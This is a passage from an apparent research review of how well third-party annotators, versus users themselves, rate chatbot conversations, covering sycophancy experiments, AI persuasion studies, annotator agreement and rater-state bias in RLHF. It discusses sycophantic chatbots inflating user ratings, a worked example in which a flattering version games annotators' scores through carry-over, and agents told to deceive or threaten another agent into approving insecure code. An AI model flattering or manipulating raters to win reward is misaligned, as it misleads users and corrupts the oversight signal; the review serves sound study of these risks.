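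In the first two experiments, participants (804 in study 2a and 801 in study 2b) each imagined being the person in one of four dilemmas. The researchers adapted the dilemmas from posts on a Reddit forum where people ask strangers whether they behaved badly, choosing cases where the strangers said yes. Each participant then read one reply, which either endorsed the person's behaviour or agreed with the strangers. Still imagining themselves as that person, they rated how right they were and how willing they were to apologise or make amends. In the live experiment (study 3), 800 people recalled a conflict of their own and discussed it over eight turns with a chatbot that was either sycophantic or not.

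The table gives the difference that sycophancy made, in points on a seven-point scale.

| Rating | Readers, study 2a | Readers, study 2b | Live chat, study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I was in the right" | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Would use the adviser again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

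Conviction rose by 62, 43 and 25 percent, and willingness to repair fell by 28, 21 and 10 percent. Participants also wrote letters to the other person in the conflict. About 75 percent of the letters written after critical replies contained an apology or an admission of fault, compared with 50 percent of those written after sycophantic replies.

Readers moved about twice as far as people who chatted, but this doesn't show that reading is riskier, because the two groups weren't in comparable situations. The readers were playing a part in a story they had just read, while the people who chatted were discussing conflicts they had lived through, knew the other person, and had probably already made up their minds. The reading experiments used cases where strangers had found the person at fault, and there was no such verdict on the real conflicts. Readers also saw a single reply, which differs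 in many ways from the eight-turn conversation in the live chat.

The experiments support a narrower conclusion. Readers who took the user's perspective rated sycophantic replies higher in quality, by at least as much as the people who were chatting did. These readers were doing roughly what annotators do when a developer asks them to estimate the user's satisfaction, and they rewarded flattery as the formal argument predicted. The strangers on Reddit were closer to annotators giving their own judgement. They heard only the poster's side and still found against the poster. But they had not read a chatbot's reply, so nobody knows whether one would have changed their verdict.

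In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), participants scored conversations between other people and chatbots. The paper leaves the comparison between such readers and people rating their own chats to future work. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) had participants discuss everyday tasks with chatbots of different temperaments themselves, for about three and a half exchanges each. They were less satisfied with an objective chatbot than with the most sycophantic one, and gave it a lower average score for respect (3.66 against 4.47). The unmodified chatbot scored about as well as the sycophantic ones. These ratings would therefore have given a developer a reason to avoid bluntness, but little reason to add flattery to the unmodified chatbot.

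Annotators may be influenced by a reply even though they know an AI wrote it. In one of the reading experiments, Cheng and colleagues told half the participants that a person had written the reply and half that an AI had, though the text was identical. People who believed it came from an AI trusted it less and rated it lower, but it shifted their judgement just as much. A reply seemed to have more influence on readers who thought its author was objective.

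A different kind of warning may work better. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) compared a label saying that the chatbot was an AI with a notice that it intended to persuade, and found that the notice reduced persuasion. The AI label added little, since 98 percent of people who saw no label already knew they were talking to an AI. The notice gave people new information, though only 79 percent remembered it afterwards. A developer could easily add a similar warning to annotators' instructions.

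### How much of the persuasion is in the text

The people in these experiments differed in both their role and what they read. Research on political persuasion comes closer to separating the two. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 language models instructed to argue for a given position on one of 707 issues. Participants rated their agreement with the position on a percentage scale before and after the conversation, which lasted seven turns and nine minutes on average.

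Some participants instead read a 200-word persuasive message. Talking to GPT-4o moved opinions 2.94 points further than reading its message, which made conversation 41 percent more persuasive. For GPT-4.5 the gap was 3.60 points, or 52 percent. Reading a message therefore moved opinions by about 7 points, roughly 70 percent of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o and two thirds of the effect with GPT-4.5.

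Someone who reads a log also reads more than 200 words. In later experiments, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared chatbots with human persuaders, including 56 elite debaters. The chatbots averaged 294 words a reply, the debaters averaged 54, and the chatbots won by 4.6 points. The researchers then limited a chatbot to about 51 words a reply and made it wait about a minute and a half before answering. Its conversations still lasted a little over six turns, but its effect fell by 4.2 points, and it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching.

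A large part of a chatbot's persuasive advantage therefore seems to come from how much it says, all of which a log preserves. But a log can't reproduce the experience of having one's own objection answered. Neither set of experiments included people who read somebody else's persuasive conversation, so the effect of reading a log may be anywhere from weaker than that of the short message to nearly as strong as that of the full conversation.

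The 2025 experiments also help explain why a careful reader would struggle. The most effective instruction told the model to pack its case with facts and evidence, and it moved people by 10.60 points, versus 8.34 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. When told to use facts and evidence, one version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under the other instructions. Across strategies, each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, and the changes that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. An annotator checking 25 claims in the three minutes that Wen and colleagues allowed would have about seven seconds for each.

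In the 2026 experiments, the chatbots' lead over human persuaders was only a little smaller with people who knew more about the issue (5.4 points) than with those who knew less (7.0 points).

When Hackenburg and colleagues gave the 2025 models information about the participant, such as their starting opinion and their reasons for it, persuasion rose by only 0.43 points on average and never by more than one point. If that held for ratings generally, there would be little benefit in using outside annotators to stop a chatbot from tailoring its tricks to the person. But the average would also be small if only a few people were very easy to target, which is the situation that Williams and colleagues simulated.

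Logs also include the user's messages, which may themselves influence the annotator. In *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025), people took part in a dialogue about eating habits alongside a second AI agent that played a listener. After an icebreaker chat, people's own attitudes shifted more when this listener was persuaded than when it remained unconvinced. When it remained unconvinced, they shifted less than with no listener present. These participants were in the conversation, so it is only a guess that someone reading a log would react the same way. If so, a log in which the user ends up grateful and convinced would sway the annotator through both the argument and the user's example.

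Cheng's and Hackenburg's teams studied survey participants who gave their own opinions, not paid annotators. The participants had no training, no rubric and no heavy weekly load of logs to read. Annotators might be more resistant because their job is to be critical, or less resistant because they are tired and have no stake in what they are reading about. Wen and colleagues did test paid evaluators, who were still misled even though they were trying to be critical and were offered a cash bonus.

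### Asking readers to point out manipulation

A reader can feel persuaded by a text and still recognise that it is manipulative. If annotators can do this reliably, a developer could ask them directly about manipulation and subtract points for it.

People seldom notice unprompted that a chatbot is manipulating them while they are talking to it. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), participants discussed financial and emotional problems with either a neutral chatbot or one of two manipulative ones. Between 76 and 87 percent of people with a manipulative chatbot found it helpful, compared with 87 to 98 percent of people with the neutral one. On financial problems, 13 percent of people with one manipulative chatbot and 29 percent with the other remarked that it seemed to have ulterior motives. On emotional problems, only 8 and 10 percent did.

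In most of the experiments in *Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026), one AI agent tried to get a second agent to approve something it should reject, such as a program with a security hole. The researchers had told the first agent to persuade, deceive or threaten. A language model scored the logs. To check its scoring, the team hired 247 people with annotation experience through Prolific, a site for recruiting research participants, and had them rate 300 logs. Two different people rated each of 53 of these logs, which shows how far readers agree.

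Annotators answered four yes-or-no questions about the first agent, and only two of them concern manipulation.

| Question about the first agent | Two annotators agree | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Did it push beyond neutral presentation? | 58% | 0.17 |
| Did it make a threat? | 77% | 0.39 |
| Did it refuse an instruction from its own side? | 66% | 0.08 |
| Did it offer to change the proposal? | 72% | 0.09 |
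| All four together | 68% | 0.27 |

Two people who read the same log agreed only slightly more often than they would by chance on the question closest to manipulation. Threats were easier to spot, presumably because a threat has to be stated to work. These figures are imprecise because there were only 53 logs.

The annotators then saw statements that the scoring model had flagged and said whether each label was correct. For false claims, they could open the documents that contained the truth. Two annotators gave the same answer about a false-claim label 77 percent of the time, but kappa was only 0.01. Most annotators accepted most labels, so two people accepting labels at random at the same rate would have agreed nearly as often. When one annotator rejected a label, a second was no more likely than chance to reject it too.

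The researchers read 48 cases in which annotators had disagreed with the scoring model and attributed almost three quarters of them to ambiguity in the rubric, so low agreement doesn't mean that the logs had fooled the annotators. For instance, annotators often stopped counting an offer to change the proposal once the second agent had turned the proposal down, whereas the model counted any offer. Annotators also rejected about a third of the statements labelled as manipulation, social engineering or an appeal to an earlier commitment, because they followed the written definitions while the model followed a broader set of examples. This disagreement was about where ordinary advocacy ends and manipulation begins.

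Agreement is much higher when the readers are specialists and the categories are tightly defined. In *DECOR* (2026), two researchers who study deception by language models labelled 600 scenarios for invented facts, concealed risks and deliberately vague wording. They reached a kappa of 0.87 on the model's written reasoning and 0.84 on its final replies, which they labelled separately, but only 0.55 on replies about education. In *Four Bridges* (2026), three annotators classified the conduct of one informed agent in 24 logs of a multi-agent game. Their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.71, which by convention supports only tentative conclusions. Most of the difficulty came from deciding whether an agent's dangerous plan had been its own idea or another agent's, and whether a deception still counted if the agent later revealed more.

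Unlike a crowdworker reading a customer's chat, these specialists knew the facts of the scenario or the game, so they could see what the system had left out. That fits with Lang and colleagues' analysis of raters who see only part of what happened.

For a developer, the practical question is how many readers it takes to get a usable signal. A standard formula from psychological testing, due to Spearman and Brown, gives the reliability of the average of k ratings as

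k·ρ / (1 + (k − 1)·ρ),

where ρ is the reliability of one rating. If kappa stands in for ρ, which is only roughly right, a kappa of 0.17 means that a developer would need about 20 annotators per log to reach a reliability of 0.8. At 0.39, six would do. Twenty readings of a log that takes 10 to 40 minutes each would cost far more than most companies would spend, so sharper definitions look like the cheaper remedy. And averaging only removes errors that differ from person to person. It does nothing about a trick that works on most readers, such as the invented statistics in the answers that Wen and colleagues collected.

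### What one log does to the rating of the next

Annotators are affected by the logs they have already read, such as a morning of conversations about abuse or fifty chats that repeat the same false claim. Psychologists have long known that people find a claim more believable once they have met it before, an effect they call illusory truth. Persuasion can also last. A month after their 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that between 36 and 42 percent of the original shift in participants' opinions remained. Those participants had taken part in a conversation, and nobody has shown the same for people who only read logs, but the effects on an annotator can't be assumed to wear off overnight.

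Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, set out how this could affect training. For a prompt x and two replies y and y′, they take the usual preference formula and let the scores depend on the rater's state θ:

P(y preferred to y′ | x, θ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(x, y; θ) − r(x, y′; θ)))).

A reward model never observes θ. It learns from the average of this probability over whatever states the raters happened to be in.

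The formula implies that some changes of mood don't affect comparisons. If a run of cheerful logs makes an annotator more generous to every reply by the same amount, the annotator's choice between two replies stays the same, because it depends only on the difference in scores. That generosity does distort single scores, such as a mark out of seven. The annotator's state distorts a comparison only if it changes which reply they like better, for example by making a strained person prefer comfort to advice.

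Suppose a change of that kind affects a share f of all the comparisons, and in those it raises the chance of picking the more comforting reply by δ. The average then moves from its normal value p₀ to

p₀ + f·δ.

With f at 20 percent and δ at 15 points, a comforting reply that should win half of its comparisons wins 53 percent. A reward model fitted to those choices scores the comforting reply about 0.12 points higher than the other reply. Under the training objective described earlier, with its penalty β for straying from the starting model, the ideal chatbot's odds of giving the comforting reply instead of the other rise by a factor of e^(0.12/β). The odds rise by about 13 percent if β is 1 and more than triple if β is 0.1, so a weak penalty can turn a small bias in the ratings into a large one in the chatbot.

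Collecting more ratings reduces the effect of annotators' states, as it would any noise, if those states vary independently and average out to normal, but it doesn't reduce a bias that most annotators share. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk add that annotators who work for one vendor on one schedule may be in similar states at the same time. In their example, 1,000 annotators in groups of 200, with a modest correlation of 0.1 within each group, provide as much information as 48 independent annotators, so a developer would also find the shared bias harder to measure.

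The authors acknowledge that all of this is a hypothesis for which they offer no data. They note that most public evidence about strain comes from content moderation and safety labelling, not from people who compare chatbot replies. Their central prediction is that annotators exposed to more distressing material will increasingly prefer replies that validate the user without reservation. Only a company with records of what each annotator has read could test this. They also propose a study that outsiders could run, which would compare three successive training stages of one public model on 200 prompts, some about grief or loneliness and some neutral. This study would test whether their measures of emotional style work, but it could not show that the annotators' state had caused any difference.

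### When the chatbot gains from carry-over

Even a real and lasting effect of this kind doesn't necessarily give the chatbot an incentive to cause it. If something in log A puts the annotator in a mood to score log B higher, training credits the increase to the replies in log B, not those in log A, because the annotator was scoring log B. If each log is its own episode, this carry-over is noise or bias in the ratings, and training doesn't favour replies for producing it.

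Within a single log, by contrast, a message that makes the annotator more lenient can raise the score of the whole conversation, so the incentive of the final-reward objective returns.

The incentive can return between logs if a developer compares whole versions of a chatbot. In an invented example, each annotator reads 20 logs in a shift and gives each a single score. A new version of the chatbot uses a flattering trick in every log. Annotators find the trick grating and take 1 point off the log, but it also leaves them slightly more indulgent, which adds 0.2 points to every later log in the shift. A log has 9.5 others before it on average, so if an annotator reads only the new version, the average log gains 1.9 points from earlier logs and loses 1, and the new version beats an honest one by 0.9 points. A developer who picks the version with the higher average then selects for the trick,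 even though it never raises the score of the log it appears in.

If a coin toss decides which of the two versions supplies each log, half of the earlier logs will contain the trick on average, so logs from both versions will gain 0.95 points. The flattering version still takes its 1-point penalty and loses the comparison by exactly that amount. Mixing the logs adds no expense and makes the carry-over raise both versions' scores equally.

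No such remedy exists for participants. People who use one chatbot every day carry its effects on them into their next conversation with it, so all their later ratings are of the chatbot that changed them. The annotators who read only the new version are in the same situation.

A slower feedback loop can occur even if the chatbot is never rewarded for changing its annotators. If reading flattering logs makes annotators like flattery more, the reward model will learn to score flattery higher, and the next chatbot will flatter more. The same annotators then read its more flattering logs, and the cycle repeats. Mixing logs at random would not stop this, because every version of the chatbot would be drifting the same way. Bringing in annotators who have not read the earlier logs would stop it for a while.

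A company could check for most of this with records it may already have. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest looking for preferences that drift during a session or shift as the share of distressing prompts rises, after accounting for changes in the prompts, the model and the instructions. They expect companies to have recorded the time of each rating more often than the annotator's identity, and hardly ever what that person has read. A more direct test would place the same log near the start of some annotators' shifts and near the end of others', and compare the scores.

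## Studies in which participants and human annotators rated the same conversations

Replacing users' ratings with annotators' ratings changes the training signal to the extent that the two groups disagree. Several teams have measured this disagreement by having participants and annotators rate the same conversations. Most asked the annotators to guess the participant's opinion, so a mismatch means the annotator guessed wrong. Fewer experiments address the separate question of whether the participant judged the conversation well.

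### Search conversations

The most detailed study concerns conversational search, in which people look things up by chatting. In *Towards Better Understanding of User Satisfaction in Open-Domain Conversational Search*, Chu, Ai and colleagues (2022) recruited 51 students and staff at a university as users, who brought their own questions. Another 25 people played the assistant because the team thought existing systems were too weak to do so, and they found answers with ordinary search engines. Over 45 days, the participants produced 1,131 usable conversations. After each one, the user rated every reply and then the whole conversation from 0 to 4, where 3 meant satisfied and 4 meant highly satisfied.

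Nine annotators, in groups of three, read conversations and graded them in the same order. The team told them to put themselves in the user's place, so they were estimating the user's satisfaction. When a group disagreed, the team let its members revise their grades, first after telling them only that they disagreed, then after showing them one another's grades, and finally after having them discuss the conversation. The table gives the results for whole conversations, using the median of each group's three grades.

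| Stage | Annotators' agreement with one another (Fleiss' kappa) | Same grade as the user | Same, with grades 3 and 4 merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| First grades | −0.13 | 33.3% | 61.6% |
| Told that they disagreed | 0.18 | 31.4% | 61.6% |
| Shown the others' grades | 0.40 | 35.8% | 64.2% |
| After discussion | 0.96 | 34.6% | 62.9% |

After discussion, the annotators agreed almost unanimously, but their grades were hardly any closer to the users'. A senior annotator who read the others' written reasons and decided alone matched the users slightly more often than the discussion did, at 37.7 percent, or 66.0 percent with the top grades merged. Single replies were easier to grade than whole conversations. The annotators' first grades matched the user's on 39 percent of replies, or 68 percent with the top grades merged.

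These figures probably understate how well annotators do on ordinary conversations. All the match rates for whole conversations are multiples of 1/159, so the team seems to have calculated them on 159 conversations, not 1,131. Kappa is negative, probably because this sample left out conversations on which the annotators had agreed from the start. Without them, at most one of the three pairs of annotators can agree on any conversation, which may well be less agreement than chance would produce. In another analysis, when all three annotators agreed, their grade matched the user's exactly 62 percent of the time, or 91 percent with the top grades merged. When only two agreed, the user's grade matched the majority's in 48 percent of cases and the dissenter's in 37 percent, so a majority vote would often discard the user's own view.

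The team also looked for the cause of the largest gaps by examining 33 conversations where the user's and annotators' grades were at least two apart. Users had given the lower grade in 29 of them.

| Who gave the lower grade | Reason | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| User | Reply too short to be useful | 8 |
| User | Reply too long to search for the useful part | 3 |
| User | Reply barely relevant | 2 |
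| User | Reply one-sided and subjective | 2 |
| User | Assistant slow to answer | 2 |
| User | Tone too aggressive | 1 |
| User | Information out of date | 1 |
| User | Reply badly organised | 1 |
| User | Assistant asked no clarifying question | 1 |
| User | No reason given | 8 |
| Annotators | Reply too short to be useful | 2 |
| Annotators | Reply barely relevant | 1 |
| Annotators | User noticed the same faults but graded high anyway | 1 |

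Annotators can't see slowness in the text, and they would need outside knowledge to notice stale information. In the other 18 cases where the user explained a low grade, the annotators could see the fault in the text but minded it less than the user did. They didn't know how much detail the user wanted or how much patience the user had left. Training a chatbot on such grades would penalize thin answers less than its users would.

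Chu and colleagues also tested whether grades for single replies could predict which of two conversations the same user had preferred. Guessing would be right half the time. Predictions from the user's own reply grades were right 86 to 88 percent of the time, and predictions from the annotators' reply grades 65 to 70 percent. The researchers acknowledge that the gap is partly an artefact of the procedure, because users graded every reply just before they graded the whole conversation, so the earlier grades were fresh in their minds.

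The best annotator-based prediction, at 70 percent, also used the user's behaviour. Chu and colleagues assumed that a user carries on only if they still have patience and don't yet have what they came for:

P(user continues after turn t) = p_t (1 − s_t)

Here p_t is the chance that the user still has patience, and s_t is the chance that they are already satisfied. Fitting this to when users stopped gave a better prediction than the annotators' grades alone, so ordinary logs contain some evidence about satisfaction that annotators don't use when they judge quality. A company that rewarded such a signal directly would have an incentive to keep people talking.

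### Chats about feelings and everyday topics

Outside annotators can roughly reconstruct the goal of a search. They are worse at rating conversations held for company or comfort, which often have no goal.

Svikhnushina and Pu used 1,920 conversations with four chatbots designed to respond with empathy. Each participant received an emotion and a short description of a situation, acted out the situation over six turns, and then rated the chatbot on politeness, empathy, likability, repetitiveness and whether it made sense, along with an overall grade. They later gave the same questionnaire to Mechanical Turk workers who had only read the conversations, and collected three readings for each task. The workers rated the chatbot's replies, which is closer to giving their own judgement than to estimating the participant's satisfaction.

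The annotators' overall scores for individual conversations correlated with the participants' at 0.32. The annotators also barely agreed with one another, with Krippendorff's alpha ranging from 0.05 for politeness to 0.11 for the overall score.

Low agreement limits how high the correlation could have been. If two sets of scores are noisy, then approximately

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one × reliability of the other).

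If alpha stands in for reliability, the Spearman-Brown formula gives the average of three readers a reliability of about 0.27, whose square root is 0.52. So even if the readers were right on average and the participants' ratings contained no noise at all, the correlation could not exceed about 0.52. Dividing 0.32 by 0.52 gives about 0.62 for an unlimited number of readers, and ten readers would reach about 0.46. Roughly speaking, some of the gap comes from using too few readers, and the rest would survive any number of them. (GPT-4 came closer to the participants than the human readers did.)

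The readers also missed patterns in the participants' ratings. Participants rated the four chatbots differently, rated conversations differently depending on whether the assigned emotion was positive or negative, and ranked the chatbots differently in the two settings. Only the difference between chatbots showed up in the readers' ratings. The test statistic for the emotional setting was 43.2 in the participants' ratings and 0.87 in the readers', where the effect was not detectable. When scores were averaged by chatbot and setting, the two groups' averages correlated at 0.97. Their rank orders matched less well (0.61), though there were too few points to be sure. Outside readers could therefore tell a developer which chatbot was much better than the others, but not which conversations had gone badly or in what circumstances.

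In *How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset*, Numaya, Moriya and colleagues (2025) asked people to describe their own emotional experiences, or to explore a topic such as the piano, in chats of about ten turns with GPT-4o or Llama 3.1. Three annotators then read each of 96 of these chats and were told to rate them as if they were the user. For the emotional chats, the annotators' ratings of how much they liked the conversation had a correlation of only 0.14 with the users' ratings, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero in a sample of 50. For the chats about a topic, the correlation was 0.35. The average ratings for the emotional chats were nearly the same, 3.47 from users and 3.50 from annotators, so annotators can get the general level right while having little idea which users were pleased.

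Numaya and colleagues mainly studied whether people prefer a chatbot that talks as they do. Users' liking for a conversation correlated strongly with how similar they found the chatbot's style to their own (0.75 in emotional chats, 0.67 in the others). Annotators' ratings of this similarity had no positive relation to users' ratings in either setting (−0.28 and 0.01). In one chat, a user wrote rather formally about doing taxes, and the chatbot answered with "Ah" and "huh?". The user's messages became more casual as the chat went on. The user rated the similarity in style 2 out of 5, while the annotators rated it 4, 4 and 5. The researchers suggest that the user remembered having to adjust, while the annotators noticed that the two sounded alike by the end.

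Komatani, Takeda and Okada (2023), in *Analyzing Differences in Subjective Annotations by Participants and Third-party Annotators*, studied Japanese speakers who chatted for 15 to 20 minutes with an on-screen character controlled by a hidden operator. Five annotators watched the video and scored how much the participant was enjoying each exchange. Sixty participants watched their own video straight afterwards and scored their own enjoyment.

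The correlation between participants' and annotators' ratings of enjoyment averaged 0.43, but ranged from 0.01 for one participant to 0.79 for another. The annotators also disagreed less about people who described themselves as agreeable (agreeableness and the spread of scores had a correlation of −0.26). Komatani and colleagues suggest that such people make more effort to show what they feel. If so, annotators' ratings would be a better guide to expressive users than to reserved ones, and a chatbot trained on those ratings would adapt less to reserved users.

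Participants and annotators also answered 18 questions about rapport, the sense of getting on with the other party. Averaged over all 18, their answers correlated at 0.34. The correlation was highest on whether the conversation had been unsatisfying (0.38), engrossing (0.35) or boring (0.32), and lowest on whether it had been friendly (0.13), positive (0.09) or cooperative (0.07). Komatani and colleagues then used principal component analysis, which looks for a few underlying scales that account for many answers. A single scale explained 79 percent of the variation in the annotators' answers and 48 percent in the participants'. The annotators seem to have formed one good or bad impression and answered most questions from it, whereas participants made finer distinctions. But the researchers averaged five annotators' answers before the analysis, which removes individual quirks, and did not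 average the participants' answers in this way. Some of the difference would therefore appear even if both groups thought in the same way.

### Requests with a clear goal

Annotators' ratings matched participants' ratings most closely in a study of voice commands, *Domain-Independent turn-level Dialogue Quality Evaluation via User Satisfaction Estimation* (Bodigutla, Wang and colleagues, 2019). Eight people pursued 30 set goals with Amazon's assistant Alexa. They rated each response by itself for half the goals, and rated the interaction so far at every turn for the other half. Three annotators listened to the recordings and rated them the same way.

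| What both groups rated | Annotators' agreement with one another | Correlation with users |
|---|---|---|
| Each response by itself | 0.94 | 0.76 |
| The interaction so far | 0.26 | 0.36 |

Annotators rated single responses on a written scale from 1, when Alexa failed to understand the user's goal, to 5, when it met the goal completely. They could also hear what happened next and were instructed to use it, so they counted it against the response if the user sighed or rephrased the request. To give a running score of the interaction so far, they had to remember earlier failures and decide how much those still mattered, and people judge that differently.

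The researchers gave the eight users goals in Alexa-style domains, such as playing music or reporting the weather, so it was easy to tell whether a response had succeeded. The 0.76 is therefore probably near the upper end of what outsiders can achieve, and it is little evidence of how well they could rate conversations with users who come to a chatbot for comfort or to think aloud.

*Ouvia* (2026) reports another favourable result, from a speech translation study that ran over several sessions. Some participants dropped out, and the researchers hired replacements to rate recorded conversations that the replacements had not taken part in. After adjusting for translation quality and other factors, the two groups' average scores differed by only 0.009 points, with no sign of a real difference. But averages can match while ratings of particular conversations differ, as they did for the emotional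 chats studied by Numaya and colleagues.

The table sets the instructions beside the results.

| Study | What annotators had | What the instructions asked | Match with participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chu and colleagues | Text of the whole search | Take the user's place | 33% exact for conversations, 39% for replies |
| Svikhnushina and Pu | Text of a six-turn chat | Answer the participants' questionnaire | Correlation 0.32 |
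| Numaya and colleagues | Text of a ten-turn chat | Judge as if they were the user | Correlation 0.14 and 0.35 |
| Komatani and colleagues | Video | Score the participant's enjoyment | Correlation 0.43 |
| Bodigutla and colleagues | Audio | Score how well a response met the goal | Correlation 0.76 |

Only Bodigutla's annotators worked from a written definition of success, and they did best, but their material was also the simplest. No study gave two groups of annotators the same conversations with different instructions, so how much the instructions matter is unknown. The other rows show that annotators are not very good at estimating a user's satisfaction. This weakens the earlier argument that estimated satisfaction brings the user's altered state back into the reward, because that argument assumed an accurate estimate. The problem remains to the extent that annotators go by the user's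 thanks.

### Agreement among annotators

Developers often check annotators against one another because they have no users to ask. In *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?*, Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues (2026) studied how reliable annotators are by this measure. They had 117 crowdworkers answer 18 questions about 200 conversations in which one person recommended films to another. The crowdworkers answered from the viewpoint of the person seeking a film, and about five of them rated each conversation.

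After the researchers adjusted for some raters being stricter than others, the average of five ratings had a reliability of 0.69 for accuracy and satisfaction and 0.67 for usefulness, which is moderate by the usual convention (0.5 to 0.75). Reliability was poor for rapport (0.47) and humanness (0.41). A single rater's reliability was 0.28 for usefulness and 0.12 for humanness. By the Spearman-Brown formula, reaching a reliability of 0.8 would take about 11 raters per conversation for usefulness and about 30 for humanness.

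The answers to different questions were also closely linked, as they were for Komatani's annotators. Ratings of satisfaction, trust, and willingness to use the system again or buy what it recommended amounted to answers to a single question. Müller and colleagues call this a halo effect, in which a general impression affects every specific answer. They recommend asking fewer questions of more people.

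All of these figures measure agreement among annotators only. The researchers had no ratings from the people who had wanted the films, so the annotators could have agreed on usefulness and still been wrong. Annotators can agree with each other and still differ from participants. Komatani's five annotators answered the rapport questions very consistently (Cronbach's alpha, a measure of consistency among raters, was between 0.81 and 0.88), yet their average correlated with the participants' at only 0.34. Chu's annotators agreed almost perfectly after discussion but matched the user's exact grade about a third of the time. Good agreement among annotators is therefore only a weak reason to trust their ratings, though poor agreement is still a reason to distrust them.

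### Lost information or removed bias

A gap between participants and outsiders could mean that the outsiders lack information or that the participants are biased. The correlation by itself can't tell these apart. Suppose a participant's rating is

U = q + w + b,

where q is the quality anyone can read from the log, w is whatever only the participant knows about how well the conversation served them, and b is bias. Suppose an ideal annotator reports q exactly, and that q, w and b are unrelated. If q and w vary equally and there is no bias, the correlation between the two ratings is √(1/2), or 0.71. If q and b vary equally and the participant has no private knowledge, it is also 0.71. In the first case the annotator's rating is worse than the user's, and in the second it is better. One needs some third measure of how well the conversation went.

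Lee, Srivastava and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction*, hired 350 people to each spend half an hour on one of five crossword puzzles, with one of four language models available to answer questions. Afterwards the players rated how helpful the model had been.

| Model | Helpfulness, out of 5 | Letters correct |
|---|---|---|
| TextDavinci | 3.14 | 63% |
| TextBabbage | 2.27 | 47% |
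| Jumbo | 2.20 | 56% |
| Davinci | 1.92 | 55% |

Players rated TextDavinci the most helpful model on all five puzzles, but those who used it were significantly more accurate on only one and significantly less accurate on another. Players who used TextBabbage rated it slightly more helpful than two other models but got the fewest letters correct. Lee and colleagues suspect that fluent, confident misinformation explains the mismatch. For instance, when a player asked who won the 2018 World Cup, TextBabbage answered the United States. Players' sense of being helped was a poor guide to which model helped more, but the experiment can't show whether any model did harm because no group played without one.

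An outside annotator with the completed grid could remove that bias. Without the grid, an annotator reading the chat would see the same confident answers, and the experiments of Wen and colleagues give little reason to expect the annotator to resist them much.

People's expectations of a model are a second source of bias. Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, gave each of 162 people one of six models from the GPT and Claude families and a web page introducing it. The page was accurate for a third of them, described a stronger model for another third, and described a weaker one for the rest. Everyone then used the model to make an image, write a message to an employer and invent funny acronyms.

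Before using the model, people who had read the flattering page rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7, while those who had read the unflattering page rated it at 4.79. Using the model narrowed this gap but did not close it. The quality of the finished work depended on the real model, not on the page. How far a participant's opinion changed during the session had almost no relation to the quality of their work (standardised coefficients of −0.01 and 0.11 on two questionnaires, neither significant). The change in opinion depended instead on whether the model had met expectations (0.47 and 0.50) and on how much more confident the participant had become in working with it (0.47 and 0.36).

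The finding is a little weaker than the paper's title suggests. When a model exceeds people's expectations, they will almost inevitably think better of it afterwards. GPT-5's scores for the quality of the work correlated with human raters' scores at only about 0.30, no better than the raters' scores correlated with one another. A noisy measure of quality would predict opinions poorly even if quality mattered. Still, an annotator who reads a log without knowing which model wrote it doesn't have this bias, and asking participants to rate anonymous models would remove much of it too. Users also know a brand's reputation before the conversation starts, so a chatbot can't get extra reward by changing it in a reply. A chatbot could, however, talk up its own abilities in its first message, and the experiment gives some reason to think that would raise its ratings, though nobody has tested this.

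Participants' ratings are also noisy. In *Understand User Opinions of Large Language Models* (2025), people rated a model they had just used and then answered an interviewer's questions about it. Their ratings were only weakly related to the feelings they expressed in the interview. A developer can't resolve such conflicts by examining the data more closely, because nobody else can check what a person felt. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025) describes self-reported emotions that looked spurious, which the researchers kept because they couldn't check them.

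Other gaps between annotators' and participants' ratings suggest that annotators lack information participants have. *AI Companions for Young Adult Caregivers* (2026) reports that human reviewers and LLM judges who read single replies preferred a chatbot called Carebot, while caregivers who talked to it about their own lives rated it no higher overall and often found it too practical. The paper attributes this to several differences between the two tests, including that one used isolated replies and the other whole conversations. It also cites research in which clinicians who read patients' questions found chatbots' answers more empathetic than doctors', while people taking part in conversations found chatbots less empathetic than human partners. A reviewer who approves of a list of tips cannot know that the caregiver wanted sympathy and has good reason to be dissatisfied.

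Some gaps come from the two groups rating different things, not from loss or bias. Lee and colleagues also had people correct model-written summaries. These editors found TextDavinci the most helpful and changed its summaries least (about 12 words, against 16 for TextBabbage). Outside readers, however, judged TextBabbage's summaries faithful to the source 89 percent of the time and TextDavinci's 65 percent. TextBabbage copied long stretches of the original, which keeps a summary accurate but leaves the editor more to do. Developers who care about helpfulness and faithfulness would benefit from collecting both ratings.

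These studies probably overstate how good participants would be as raters for training. Nearly all the conversations were short and one-off, so the chatbot had little time to change the participant, and none of the systems had trained on these participants' ratings. The studies therefore gave little chance to observe the main benefit of outside annotators, that the chatbot hasn't influenced them, while annotators lacked information that participants had from the first message. In the live chats of Cheng and colleagues, sycophancy raised users' ratings within eight turns, which suggests that the balance can change quickly.

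An annotator who doesn't share the participant's bias may still miss the problem. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts labelled chatbots' emotional support for soothing, for helping the person to see the situation differently (reframing), and for endorsement. They agreed well on soothing (a kappa of 0.80) and reasonably on reframing (0.69), but less on endorsement (0.40), which matters most for catching sycophancy. The uncertainty range for the endorsement kappa ran from nearly zero to 0.64.

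### What a log contains and what it leaves out

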